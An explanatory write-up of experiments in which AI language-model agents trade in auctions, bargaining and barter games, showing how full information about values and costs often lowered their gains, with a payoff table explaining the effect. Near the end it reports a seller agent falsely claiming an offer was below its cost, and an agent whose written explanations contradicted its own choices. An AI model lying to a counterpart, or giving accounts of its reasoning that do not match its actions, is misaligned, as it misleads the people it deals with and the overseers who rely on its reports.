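With partial information, agents knew how the buyers ranked by what the item was worth to them and how the sellers ranked by cost. With full information, they knew the exact values and costs. Full information lowered the total gains from trade for nine of the ten models. Claude Opus 5.5 agents achieved 94.6% of the maximum gains with partial information but only 64.1% with full information. Grok 4.7's share dropped from 97.4% to 62.1%. The auctions still paired the right buyers and sellers, who could have achieved more than 99% of the possible gains. But sellers asked for more, buyers offered less with nearly every model, and many buyers' offers fell below the asking prices of the sellers they were paired with.

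Suppose an item costs the seller 40 and is worth 80 to the buyer. If both name the same price between 40 and 80, neither can gain by changing their price alone, so every price in that range is an equilibrium. For simplicity, let each side name either 50 or 70.

| Gain to seller and buyer | Buyer bids 70 | Buyer bids 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Seller asks 50 | 20, 20 | 10, 30 |
| Seller asks 70 | 30, 10 | 0, 0 |

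This is a game of Chicken in which the crash is a failed trade. With full information, both sides know how much the other could concede, which may encourage them to hold out. This would explain why the losses were concentrated in markets where even the least profitable efficient trade had a wide margin. When margins were narrow, full information increased the number of trades for several models.

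Failed trades don't prove that the agents predicted each other badly. In the mixed equilibrium of this example, both sides have correct conjectures, but each holds out half the time, so a quarter of the trades fail. Erdogan and colleagues recorded the auction prices, but not what agents expected the others to bid or ask.

Copies of a model could have avoided the problem if they had shared a habit of splitting the difference, since both sides knew enough to name 60. But full information also lowered the gains when the buyers and sellers were different models. The gains fell by 5 to 15 percentage points in all six pairings of four of the models.

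Full information often helped more when agents took turns. In a separate bargaining game, one side proposed a price and the other saw it before responding, so neither had to guess the other's current price. With up to four messages, full information raised GPT-5.1's agreement rate from 70% to 93%, although the gains were divided less evenly. In another game, agents bartered ten kinds of goods. Exact values helped them find better exchanges, and nine of the ten models achieved higher total gains than with rankings alone.

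The bargaining agents also wrote private explanations of their choices, which sometimes included a conjecture about the other agent. In one negotiation where the agents had no information about each other, the seller, Claude Sonnet 5, had a cost of 22.4, and the buyer, GPT-5.1, valued the item at 26.6. The seller falsely claimed that an offer of 25 was below its cost. The buyer wrongly concluded that the cost was probably a little above 25 and raised its offer to 26. The deal failed because the seller rejected this offer too, giving up a gain of 3.6.

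These explanations are an imperfect guide to why an agent acted as it did. When negotiating with copies of itself, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to accept a loss-making price 13 times. In 11 of those cases, it recommended rejecting the offer in its own explanation.
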